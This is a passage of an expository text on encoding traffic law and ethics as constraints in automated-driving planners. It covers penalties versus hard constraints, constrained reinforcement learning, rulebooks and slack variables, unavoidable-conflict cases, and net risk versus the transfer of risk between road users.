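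Suppose a planner treats a collision as equal to a billion seconds of delay. Sensor noise might make its estimated probability of a collision in a clear lane vary between 1 and 30 in a billion. The expected penalty for staying in the lane then varies between 1 and 30 seconds, and the car may brake or swerve to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. With a large enough penalty, even a tiny probability dominates the decision. Gerdes and Thornton compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great.

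Large weights cause a different problem for software that learns from experience. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyses a car learning to overtake. The car gets a reward between −1 and 1 for an ordinary attempt and −r for an accident, which happens with probability p. Accidents reduce the average reward by p·r. If p·r is small, the learner may prefer reckless driving, because the extra successful overtakes outweigh the occasional crash.

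To keep accidents down to one in a billion attempts, the accident penalty r has to be much larger than a billion. The variance of the reward, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, is then roughly p·r², where p is the probability of an accident. If r is 10 billion, the variance is about 100 billion, even though ordinary attempts always score between −1 and 1. The learner would need a billion attempts on average to see one accident, and that accident would outweigh everything it had learned from the rest.

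Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that engineers should put hard constraints outside the learned part of the software. In their design, a learned component chooses "desires", such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to let in. A conventional planner then finds the path that best fits those desires, subject to hard constraints against leaving the road or getting too close to another vehicle. They demonstrated the design on a stretch of road where cars merge from both sides, but they used proprietary software and didn't present the result as a reproducible experiment.

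### Maximising a task subject to a moral principle

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' constraints dealt with collisions. In 2021, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, gave a general version that could use other moral rules. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations a system can be in, the actions available in each, the probability of each result and the reward it brings. A policy π specifies what to do in every situation. The system solves

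maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

where V^π is the value of the policy for the task and ρ is a moral principle that classifies each policy as moral or immoral. The principle stays separate from the task, so developers don't have to convert moral requirements into rewards.

The formula applies to whole policies, unlike Arkin's ethical governor, which checked one proposed action at a time. Svegliato and colleagues call such a governor short-sighted. It could let a car enter a road where every later option is bad, whereas an optimiser that works with whole policies can choose another road at the start.

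Researchers have written simplified versions of three ethical theories as constraints on an autonomous car. Under divine command theory, the car must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. Under prima facie duties, a theory on which moral duties can conflict, the car incurs a penalty each time it neglects a duty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a set tolerance. Under virtue ethics, the car may take only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same situation.

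The "price of morality" measures what the principle costs the task. It is the largest difference, over all starting situations, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best moral policy:

ψ = max over s of |V^moral(s) − V^best(s)|

In the stop-sign example, a ban on rolling causes a loss of 25 seconds at a crossing with nine cars waiting, but the average loss over the 1,000 crossings is 3.85 seconds. The 25 seconds is the loss from imposing the whole principle, while the Lagrange multiplier gives the loss from making a constraint slightly stricter.

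Svegliato and colleagues simulated a car making three trips across a small city. On each road, the car could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and it met heavy pedestrian traffic 20% of the time. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the best policy with no moral principle, where value depends on travel time.

| Constraint on the car | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
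|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also, never drive at the limit among many pedestrians | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Neglect duties up to a tolerance of 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Neglect duties up to a tolerance of 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Copy a cautious driver | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Also, avoid highways, the school and the college | 41% | 94% | 30% |

The two theories, the cautious exemplar and the longer list of forbidden states, increased travel time by exactly the same amount here. Avoiding certain places had a far larger effect. On the first trip, each extra unit of tolerance cut the added travel time by about 1.4 percentage points, which is roughly what a Lagrange multiplier would measure.

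The tolerance could also make the car's behaviour random. With a tolerance of 9, the best policy on one trip was to choose at random between driving at the limit and speeding on the first road when there were few pedestrians. Randomising let the optimiser use the whole tolerance, much as it might roll at 40 of the 90 middle crossings to use up an allowance of 50. This makes mathematical sense, but a company would struggle to explain to a court why its car decides at random whether to speed.

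Svegliato and colleagues also compared the constraint form with ordinary rewards in a study of seven planning and robotics experts, none with experience in ethics. Each expert completed two tasks, which required a simulated car to follow the same rules. In one task they changed the car's rewards, and in the other they defined duties, penalties and a tolerance. The car could never speed among many pedestrians. It could speed among few pedestrians, or drive at the speed limit among many, at most once per trip on average.

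Every policy built with duties met the requirements and was as fast as they allowed, with exactly one breach on average. Most policies built with rewards failed. Some were faster but broke the rules too often, and others were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards.

The times are weak evidence, because only seven people took part and the researchers were testing their own method. The requirement also favoured that method, because "at most once on average" is already a tolerance. The errors are more convincing because they match the mathematics. Someone adjusting rewards must find a penalty that produces exactly one breach, and as with the 50 rolls, the number of breaches can jump past the target.

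### What training with constraints achieved in 2025–26

Much of the recent work concerns systems that learn how to act. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that developers of deep learning systems should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. It gives a small problem that no fixed penalty can solve, which is to minimise cos x for angles between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees.

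If developers replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c·sin x, no penalty weight c gives 30 degrees, because the penalised function is lowest at the ends of the range. Any weight below 1 gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives 0 degrees, which satisfies the limit but produces the worst possible value of cos x. At exactly 1, 0 and 90 degrees are equally good.

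Ramirez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusted the multiplier during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

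Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability matters more for legal duties. Lowering a penalty from 30 to 20 looks like routine tuning, but changing "no rolling stops" to "up to five in 1,000" visibly relaxes the requirement. They still recommend penalties for soft preferences, and they acknowledge that a system can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it in use.

For a car that learns by trial and error, the usual tool is constrained reinforcement learning. The software tries to maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit d. After each round of training, the method adjusts the multiplier:

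new λ = max(0, old λ + η·(cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the software breaks the rule too often, λ rises, and if it has some allowance left, λ falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

This penalty can overshoot. With the allowance of 50 rolls, λ starting at 14 seconds and η at 0.04, the car rolls 100 times, which is 50 too many, so λ rises to 16. The car then rolls only 10 times, so λ falls to 14.4 and the car goes back to 100 rolls. The average over many rounds approaches 50, but the car exceeds the limit in more than two rounds out of five.

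In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) reduced such swings by making the multiplier respond to the current breach and how fast the cost is rising, as well as to accumulated breaches. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a further reduction but leaves tests on real robots to future work.

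Spoor and colleagues compared two adjustment methods on eight simulated navigation and speed-control tasks, using nearly 2,500 training runs. The results were highly sensitive to the multiplier, and the better method depended on the task and on how strict the limit was. If a team changes its limit, its old training method may therefore no longer work.

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, whichever adjustment method is used. The probability of an unsafe state can therefore remain unacceptably high, as Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. *Brain-SAD* (2026) finds both these cumulative limits and constraints applied at every instant too inflexible for changing traffic. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang,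 Zhan and colleagues (2025) achieved "near-zero" violations in simulations of multi-lane roads, which may be excellent for a risk target but falls short of a prohibition.

### Learned planners with no place for a constraint

An end-to-end planner turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. It may never produce a list of possible paths, so engineers have no obvious place to enforce v(x) = 0 by discarding the unlawful ones. They can influence the planner through its training examples and rewards, or check its commands afterwards.

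Designers often express requirements as rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rule compliance as one of many reward terms, with comfort, efficiency and progress towards the destination. It is hard to make a car stop dependably this way, as *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows. The framework's designers first penalised the car for failing to brake within set distances of red lights and pedestrian crossings, but it didn't stop consistently. They then added a "virtual leader", an imaginary vehicle ahead of the car, so that it would stop as it would behind real traffic.

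A system trained on examples of driving can learn to break the law without anyone instructing it to. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model on about 20,000 images from simulated drives by an automated expert. The model takes an image and a written instruction, and produces throttle and steering commands with a written explanation. After learning to copy the expert, it obeyed the speed rule on icy roads only 43.6% of the time, because the expert had not always followed the rules. It never slowed down when it had to give way to pedestrians. A model trained on human drivers could learn rolling stops in the same way.

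Dagda and colleagues then trained the model further, using three rules based on the UK's Highway Code. For each possible action, a separate program predicted the car's motion and gave +1 for each relevant rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke. The reward was the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for compliance, minus a penalty for departing from the expert's action. With the best training method, the model passed 97.6% of checks, up from 92.9%. It passed every test on giving way and on speed in icy conditions, but still sometimes followed other cars too closely.

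In this reward, the rules are still penalties. Suppose three rules apply, and the expert applies full throttle when obeying one of them requires none. Copying the expert breaks that rule and scores about 0.37. Obeying all three scores 1.05 but loses 1 for departing from the expert, leaving 0.05, so the training would favour breaking the rule.

The perfect score for giving way means only that the car began to slow down, whether or not it then stopped. The researchers tested the model on recorded images from a simulator, so its commands never affected what happened next. They also used another AI model to identify pedestrians and road conditions, both for training and for scoring. If that model missed a pedestrian, the score would not reflect the mistake.

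A company that wants an actual constraint can keep the learned planner and put a conventional one after it, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did. *DRIVE* (2025) takes a related approach, learning limits such as safe following distances from driving data and enforcing the hard ones with a separate planner. But limits learned from data can reflect the drivers' habits, so the company would have to specify the duty to stop explicitly. The second planner would also need its own information about where the stop line is, because steering and throttle commands alone don't show whether the car is about to cross it.

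## When not every constraint can be met

Hard constraints remove paths from the planner's options, and sometimes they leave none. Suppose a fridge falls off a van 22 metres ahead of an automated car doing 72 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop, so if it stays in its lane it hits the fridge at about 25 km/h. The oncoming lane is empty, so the car could pass safely by moving two metres sideways, but it would have to cross a double line, which the law forbids. If the engineers made "do not collide" and "do not cross a double line" hard constraints, the car may have no permitted path.

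There might still be room on the pavement, unless a third constraint forbids driving there. A new constraint can remove paths but never add any, so the more constraints engineers impose, the more likely the feasible set is to be empty. Gerdes and Thornton make this point and add that software must then do more than report that no ideal action exists, because the car is still moving.

### Exceptions and slack variables

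The simplest remedy is to write an exception into the rule, such as an "unless" clause that permits crossing a double line to avoid a collision. But whoever writes the exception has to foresee the conflict. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) report that the self-driving cars at their company, nuTonomy, used about 15 rules. They say complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". With 15 rules, there are 105 pairs that could conflict, and with 200 there are 19,900. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) call listing every combination cumbersome and often intractable.

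Slack variables deal with conflicts that nobody foresaw. Engineers replace a constraint g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) ≤ s, where the slack s ≥ 0 measures how far the path x breaks the rule. They then add w·s to the objective function. If the weight w is high enough, s stays at zero whenever some path satisfies every constraint. Gerdes and Thornton suggest giving more important rules higher weights, so that a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then other objects.

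The fridge example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the engineers set a penalty of 100 points for each km/h of impact speed and 1,000 points for each metre the car strays over the double line.

| Distance to the fridge | Impact speed if the car brakes in its lane | Cost of braking | Cost of crossing by 2 metres | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 24.9 km/h | 2,490 | 2,000 | Crosses the line |
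| 24 m | 14.4 km/h | 1,440 | 2,000 | Hits the fridge |

At 24 metres, the car has a minor crash rather than cross a line with nobody on the other side. A penalty of 1,000 points per km/h would correct this case. But the engineers must choose the weights before they know the distances, and very large weights cause the erratic braking and steering described earlier.

The shape of the penalty also affects whether the car crosses the line. If each metre over the line brings a benefit b, perhaps because the path is smoother, a penalty of w·s keeps the car on its own side whenever w is larger than b. Many planners use w·s² instead, and the best choice is then s = b/(2w). If b is 10 and w is 1,000, the car strays 5 millimetres over the line. Doubling the weight halves that distance, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

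In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, accepted that drawback because squared penalties made their software more reliable at finding a path. They sorted the rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), with weights ranging from 1 to 100 million. Even then, a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a breach in a higher one, and even collision avoidance has a slack variable, which allows the rule to be broken at a penalty. In 150 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner relaxed its limit on distance from other road users in 2.5% of time steps and the speed limit in 1.6%.

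The planner logs how far it relaxes each rule, so an engineer can review those decisions afterwards. But the log covers only the rules that someone wrote into the planner. Of the 25 rules used to score the simulations, 12 had no term of their own in the planner, including the rule to stop at stop signs.

### Strict ranking

Engineers can avoid choosing weights by ranking the rules in a lexicographic ordering. The planner compares paths on the top rule and uses the second rule only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With collisions ranked above the double line, the car crosses the line at both distances in the table, because no improvement on the second rule can make up for a crash.

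Exact ranking takes more computation, since the planner solves one problem for each level of rules and another for performance. Engineers therefore often imitate it with widely separated weights, such as 100, 10 and 1. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) worked out which weights reproduce the ranking. In nine of the eleven types of driving scenario they could calibrate, the resulting weights were nearly equal across the tiers. Where the scenarios did set a minimum weight, the comfort rules needed about 89, but the usual method supplied 10. Weights that reproduced the ranking at one moment typically failed at the next moment sampled. They recommend monitoring the weighted planner and switching to exact ranking when it goes wrong, although their monitor caught only some of the failures.

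A different fault of exact ranking is that it ignores how badly a rule is broken. Halder and colleagues give the example of one path that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the second, and another that scores 3.006 and 2. Exact ranking selects the first path, although its advantage on the top rule is only 0.001.

The same thing can happen with the fridge if the top rule scores the estimated probability of a collision. Suppose one path crosses the double line by two metres and carries a risk of 21 in a million. Another takes the car fully into the oncoming lane for the next 100 metres, at a risk of 20 in a million. Strict ranking selects the second, even though the difference of one in a million is far smaller than the likely error in either estimate. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that two scores on a continuous scale are very unlikely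 to be equal. If the top rule always gives the paths slightly different scores, the traffic law below it never affects the decision.

Halder and colleagues' remedy is to group violations into steps, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h counts the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while 10 km/h counts as worse. They illustrate it with a broken-down vehicle blocking a lane, ranking collisions first, progress second and staying in lane third:

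| Path | Collision step | Progress step | Lane step | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision step, plus 4 times the progress step, plus the lane step. Progress has at most six steps and lane-keeping three, so together they add at most 27. Each collision step adds 32, so the lower rules can never outweigh it. The planner can therefore minimise a single number and still preserve the ranking.

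Steps can also reverse the original order, because only the lower rules separate two paths that fall within the same step on a higher rule. Whoever sets the width of the steps therefore decides which breaches count as equally bad. In 10,000 randomly generated test problems, finer steps brought the results closer to exact ranking. Finer steps are not always better, though, because exact ranking was too sensitive.

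*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) instead gives each rule a threshold, below which all paths count as equally acceptable. In its example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a group of people walking along the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to do so if the car slows, because they think it is giving way.

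| What the car does | Probability of hitting someone | Lower-ranked rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Slows gently | 1 in 100 | Keeping traffic moving |
| Brakes hard to a stop | None | Keeping traffic moving, comfort |
| Moves one metre out of its lane | None | Lane-keeping |

If lane-keeping ranks second and no rule has any tolerance, the car brakes hard to a stop, as it would for every such group it met. If the engineers tolerate a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, it keeps its speed. If they tolerate less than that but allow a metre of lane deviation, it moves over. The probabilities are illustrative, and no company could defend hitting someone once in every 1,000 groups. But a threshold on the top rule is a level of acceptable risk, of the kind a hazard analysis requires, so the engineers still had to choose one after ranking the rules.

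### Stopping as a fallback

A car can also stop when it finds no permitted path. In Halder and colleagues' framework, a planner first looks for a path that satisfies every rule, and a second program may try to repair one that nearly does. If both fail, the planner looks for the path that breaks the rules least. A safety operator or an automated checker should then approve the deliberate violation. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This resembles the German procedure described earlier.

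The procedure works for the broken-down vehicle because the car can wait behind it while somebody decides. It fails with the fridge because the car has about a second to act, which is too short for a human to approve anything, and braking in the lane causes the crash. Stopping can also break a rule, as when an ambulance is waiting behind. It is a useful fallback only if the car can stop safely and stay there without blocking anyone who urgently needs to pass.

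### How a rulebook compares paths

Censi and colleagues combined scoring and ranking in what they call a rulebook. Each rule assigns a path a violation score, which is zero if the path complies. For example, crossing the lane divider by up to one metre might score 1, as in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The score should help determine what the car does when it has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car already over the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down, but it can if the rule scores the time spent speeding. A collision rule can score the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

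Rulebooks have no concept of infeasibility. Every path gets scores, including the catastrophic ones, and the planner takes the least bad.

The ranking can be partial. One rule may outrank another, two may have equal rank, or nobody may have ranked them against each other. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, some higher-ranked rule exists that x breaks less. Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle in its lane:

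| Path | Blocked by the obstacle? | Leaves the lane? | Too close to the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive up to the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: go round it across the lane boundary | No | Yes | No |
| D: as C, but by a longer route | No | Yes | No |

In the rulebook, "do not get blocked" ranks highest and "keep the route short" ranks lowest. The lane-keeping and clearance rules are not ranked against each other. Path A is the worst because it breaks the top rule, and C is better than D because it is shorter. But the rulebook does not rank B against C, because B breaks the clearance rule more, C breaks the lane-keeping rule more, and no higher rule separates them.

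Censi and colleagues see this gap as an advantage. A regulator can set the priorities that matter to the public, and each manufacturer can set the rest. The car takes B if its manufacturer ranks lane-keeping above clearance, and C if it ranks clearance higher. The team confirmed this in a planning experiment with software for a Renault Zoe.

In another experiment, the experimenters fed the car's software false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and the experimenters limited its braking to 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a crash. When the planner treated all collisions equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the planner prioritised avoiding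 collisions that would be the car's fault over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

The second rulebook therefore led to a faster collision in order to keep the car blameless. A company's lawyers might prefer that outcome, but the people in the other vehicle might not. Censi and colleagues say that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

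Developers can add a rule with the lowest priority to a rulebook without changing any existing preference, but a rule inserted higher up may reverse decisions the car made before. New traffic laws will usually rank above comfort, so a change in the law could force a company to retest behaviour it had already approved.

Later work has made rulebooks more flexible. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats a weighted sum as a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank, and a strict ranking as one in which every rule has its own rank. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, sorts rules into groups so that developers can reorder whole groups for different driving conditions, and offers its own orderings only as baselines. Reordering makes sense in fog or near a school, but it makes a public ranking harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to approve both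 the orders and the conditions that trigger them.

### Breaking traffic rules on purpose

All of these methods can produce a car that deliberately breaks a traffic law, and people disagree about when that is acceptable. An expert group advising the European Commission addressed this question in 2020, in the fourth of its recommendations on automated vehicles. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed and colleagues set out what is needed to follow that recommendation and let such vehicles break traffic rules to minimise road risk, with appropriate transparency.

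Reed and colleagues consider two cases, speeding and mounting the pavement. They argue that current traffic rules do not suit automated vehicles, but that writing new rules just for them would be inappropriate. They propose "ethical goal functions" instead. Public bodies would define these functions with input from citizens, and developers would optimise them. The functions could differ between regions and change over time, and manufacturers could still give their cars different characters.

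This would at least take the choice of values away from the manufacturers. But a goal function is an objective function, so a large enough gain can outweigh a traffic rule unless the function includes hard limits. The car might mount the pavement even when it could have stayed on the road, if the function favoured doing so. Differences between makes of car would also make it harder for pedestrians to predict what an approaching car will do.

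Gerdes has worked with Ford on the narrower question of when the law itself excuses a violation. Some excuses are explicit. Gerdes and Thornton note that police cars and ambulances may pass red lights in an emergency. Many legal systems also excuse a driver who breaks a traffic rule to escape immediate danger. If such an excuse covers crossing the double line to avoid the fridge, the constraint "never cross a double line" is stricter than the law, and engineers should write the exception into it. They can do this without claiming that safety entitles a car to disobey the law.

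Such an excuse would not cover every violation that improves safety. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a limit of 65 miles per hour where most people drive at 80, so obeying the limit and matching the traffic could both increase the risk of an accident. Gerdes and Thornton report that Google programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit when doing so was safer. Unlike the car approaching the fridge, a car on that highway can obey the law, though doing so may be more dangerous.

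A ranking with collision *risk* at the top treats the two situations alike, and would also permit rolling stops if they did prevent rear-end collisions. Engineers who want to permit only the emergency manoeuvre can use the sequence that Halder and colleagues describe, in which the planner considers violations only after failing to find a path that breaks no rule. They then need to count only collisions that the car predicts with reasonable confidence, because if any slight risk counts as a breach, every path breaks a rule and the planner always considers violations.

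### Whether ranking brings the weighing back

Constraints were supposed to stop engineers from trading a legal duty against other benefits. A critic could say that a ranked rule still allows this trade, since the car breaks the rule whenever something more important is at stake. Halder and colleagues' example of a broken-down vehicle supports this objection in one respect, because their combined score is a weighted sum.

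Unlike ordinary penalties, the weights in that sum are set so that no amount of lower-ranked benefit can outweigh even one step of violation of a higher-ranked rule. Under the earlier penalty of 10 seconds, nine cars waiting behind were enough to make a car roll through a stop sign. If stopping outranks avoiding delay, no number of waiting cars can have that effect. The company has still judged that stopping matters more than delay, but it has not set an amount of delay that would justify breaking the rule.

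That reply depends on where the duty ranks. Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying in lane, which is sensible when the car is stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. But if a company ranked progress above stopping at stop signs, its car would hardly ever stop at them, even though the ranking was strict. Thresholds, steps and rules of equal rank also bring in some weighing. In Censi and colleagues' third experiment, the planner added a penalty for changing lanes near a junction to a penalty for turning, and the path it chose depended on their relative weight. The critic is therefore right about much of how a rulebook works, although an outsider can at least see which duties the company has allowed to be weighed against each other.

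Some constraints do not need a place in the ranking. "Avoid collisions" and "stay in lane" require the vehicle to achieve particular outcomes, and in some situations it cannot achieve both. A ban on using a person's age requires only that the software leave that information out, which it can do in any emergency. Engineers can keep that ban absolute by not writing any rule that scores paths by age.

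## Limits on who bears the risk

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 pedestrians. A company has two designs for a driverless car, either of which could replace every human driver there.

| | Deaths in cars | Deaths on foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Design A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Design B | 42 | 18 | 60 |

Net risk is the total risk to everyone affected, regardless of who bears it. An optimiser that minimises net risk picks A. Both designs have the positive risk balance that the German ethics code requires, because they kill fewer people than human drivers do. But A doubles the number of pedestrians killed, which is a risk transfer, a shift of risk from one group to another.

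If the engineers add a constraint that no group may be worse off than before, this rules out A and the optimiser selects B. Design B results in ten more deaths a year than A, with 32 more among people in cars and 22 fewer among pedestrians.

### Why a hazard table misses the pattern

In a hazard analysis, engineers assess one hazardous event at a time. An engineer assessing design A might write one row for a car that fails to see someone on a crossing and another for a car that brakes too late near a bus stop. The ratings in these rows don't depend on how many other pedestrians the fleet kills that year. The rating classes are broad, so pedestrian deaths could double without changing any integrity level. The table also leaves out the 20 pedestrians whom human drivers used to kill.

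The pattern of who is harmed can be objectionable even if every row passes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet that halves total deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Engineers could add a row for school buses, but only after someone had noticed the pattern. Because total deaths have fallen, noticing it requires adding up the risk for each group separately and comparing each figure with the one for human driving.

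A limit on a group's risk needs estimates from hazard analysis. It works as a constraint because the company cannot offset a breach with lives saved in another group.

### Koopman and Widen's case against relying on net risk

Koopman and Widen agree that a driverless car should cause less total harm than human drivers. They object to treating this as the only test, partly because the comparison is easy to get wrong. A new car on empty city streets in good weather should crash less often than the average American's car, which is 12 years old and is also driven on dangerous country roads and in snow. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest, the Turnpike. A driverless car that kept to the Turnpike and had twice the death rate of human drivers there would still look two and a half times safer than human drivers on the most dangerous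 type of road.

The choice of human driver for comparison matters almost as much. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, puts a 60-year-old driver at about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old, so a claimed improvement of 10% means little unless the company says which drivers it is comparing its car with. In medicine, there may be nobody to compare the system with. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, point out that an autonomous diagnostic system in a remote region may not replace any existing service, so without it patients would get no diagnosis.

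A fair comparison also has to separate the effect of the automated driver from that of the rest of the car. Suppose an old fleet kills 100 people a year, and the same drivers in new cars with automatic emergency braking would kill 80. If a company switches on its automated driver in the new cars and 90 people die, it can truthfully claim a 10% improvement on the old fleet, although its software has made the new cars 12.5% more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an estimate by the researcher Noah Goodall that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

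Even a perfect comparison of total harm does not show whether risk has shifted from one group to another. Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which people might reject although it saves 900 lives overall. Koopman and Widen expect the public to object whenever a distinguishable group is worse off, especially a vulnerable one such as children, cyclists or road workers. They also include shifts of risk over time, in which today's road users bear the risk of immature software so that later ones can benefit.

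Some transfers of risk are deliberate, as when a car in an unavoidable crash steers towards one person to spare another. Koopman and Widen suggest that once the software calculates that the car is likely to hurt somebody, it may try to reduce the harm but may not steer into anyone who was not already in danger. A car about to hit a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that a utilitarian would probably not consider this constraint optimal, but they defend it as easy to define and consistent with the German ethics code.

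Koopman and Widen want courts to judge a computer driver's negligence by the same standard as a human driver's, and to hold its manufacturer responsible. Courts decide whether a driver was at fault on the facts of the case, and in Koopman and Widen's words, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. That fleet would meet both a net risk requirement and a limit on pedestrian deaths, so neither can replace the rule that cars must stop.

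Koopman and Widen also don't want companies to excuse crashes because someone else was at fault. If human drivers rear-end robotaxis twice as often as ordinary cars, the robotaxis are contributing to the danger, even if no court ever blames them. Koopman and Widen would therefore require a fleet to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all the crashes it is involved in.

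Some concerns about equity have little to do with the total amount of harm. People injured by a prototype in a poor district may receive less compensation than people with the same injuries in a rich one. A company may also let a badly supervised test driver take the blame for immature software. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the driver accepted a plea deal and the company faced no criminal charge, although federal investigators had found profound deficiencies in its safety culture.

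### What the European expert group recommended

The expert group that advised the European Commission on breaking traffic rules made 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Under the first, automated vehicles must not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, or put any category of road user at greater risk. Design B meets this requirement for each category of road user, but design A does not.

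Recommendation 1 also stops a company from using cleaner air or less congestion to justify extra injuries. It applies to each new model and each software update, so a company cannot average a dangerous version with safer ones. But each version is compared with conventional driving, not with the previous version, so an update could make the cars more dangerous to cyclists and still comply, as long as they remained safer than human drivers.

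Recommendation 5 aims to reduce existing inequalities among road users. Researchers would compare the harm each group suffers with the time it spends on the road. If cyclists suffered a disproportionate share, regulators could require cars to slow down near them and give them more room. Other road users might then have less room, but the total harm to them must not rise above its current level. Bonnefon and colleagues add that there must be evidence that cars can reliably detect the group being protected.

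Design B satisfies recommendation 1 but does badly on recommendation 5. It cuts deaths in cars by almost half and deaths on foot by only a tenth, so the pedestrians' share of all deaths rises from 20% to 30%. If people walk and ride as much as before, the ratio of the pedestrian death rate to the rate in cars grows by about 70%. Menon and Alexander would ask the company to justify this too, because they count an increase in one group's share of the risk as a transfer, even if the total risk has fallen.

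Developers could ask for more than "no group worse off". Menon and Alexander describe one such aim, fairness in improvement, which is to reduce every risk by a similar absolute amount. Applied to groups, it would favour a design that killed 60 people in cars and none on foot. That design has the same total deaths as B and saves 20 people in each group. Another aim, fairness in outcome, is to bring all the risks to a similar level by reducing the worst ones first. Menon and Alexander report that Google had partly adopted this aim by making it a priority to avoid unprotected road users.

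### The case for judging by the total

People who make positive risk balance the main test hold that every death matters equally, whether the victim was in a car or on foot, so a company that can choose between 50 deaths and 60 should choose 50. According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry in particular uses positive risk balance to guide what it considers acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that the term usually means a lower fatality rate than comparable human-driven vehicles, but recommends also considering injuries and the distribution of risk.

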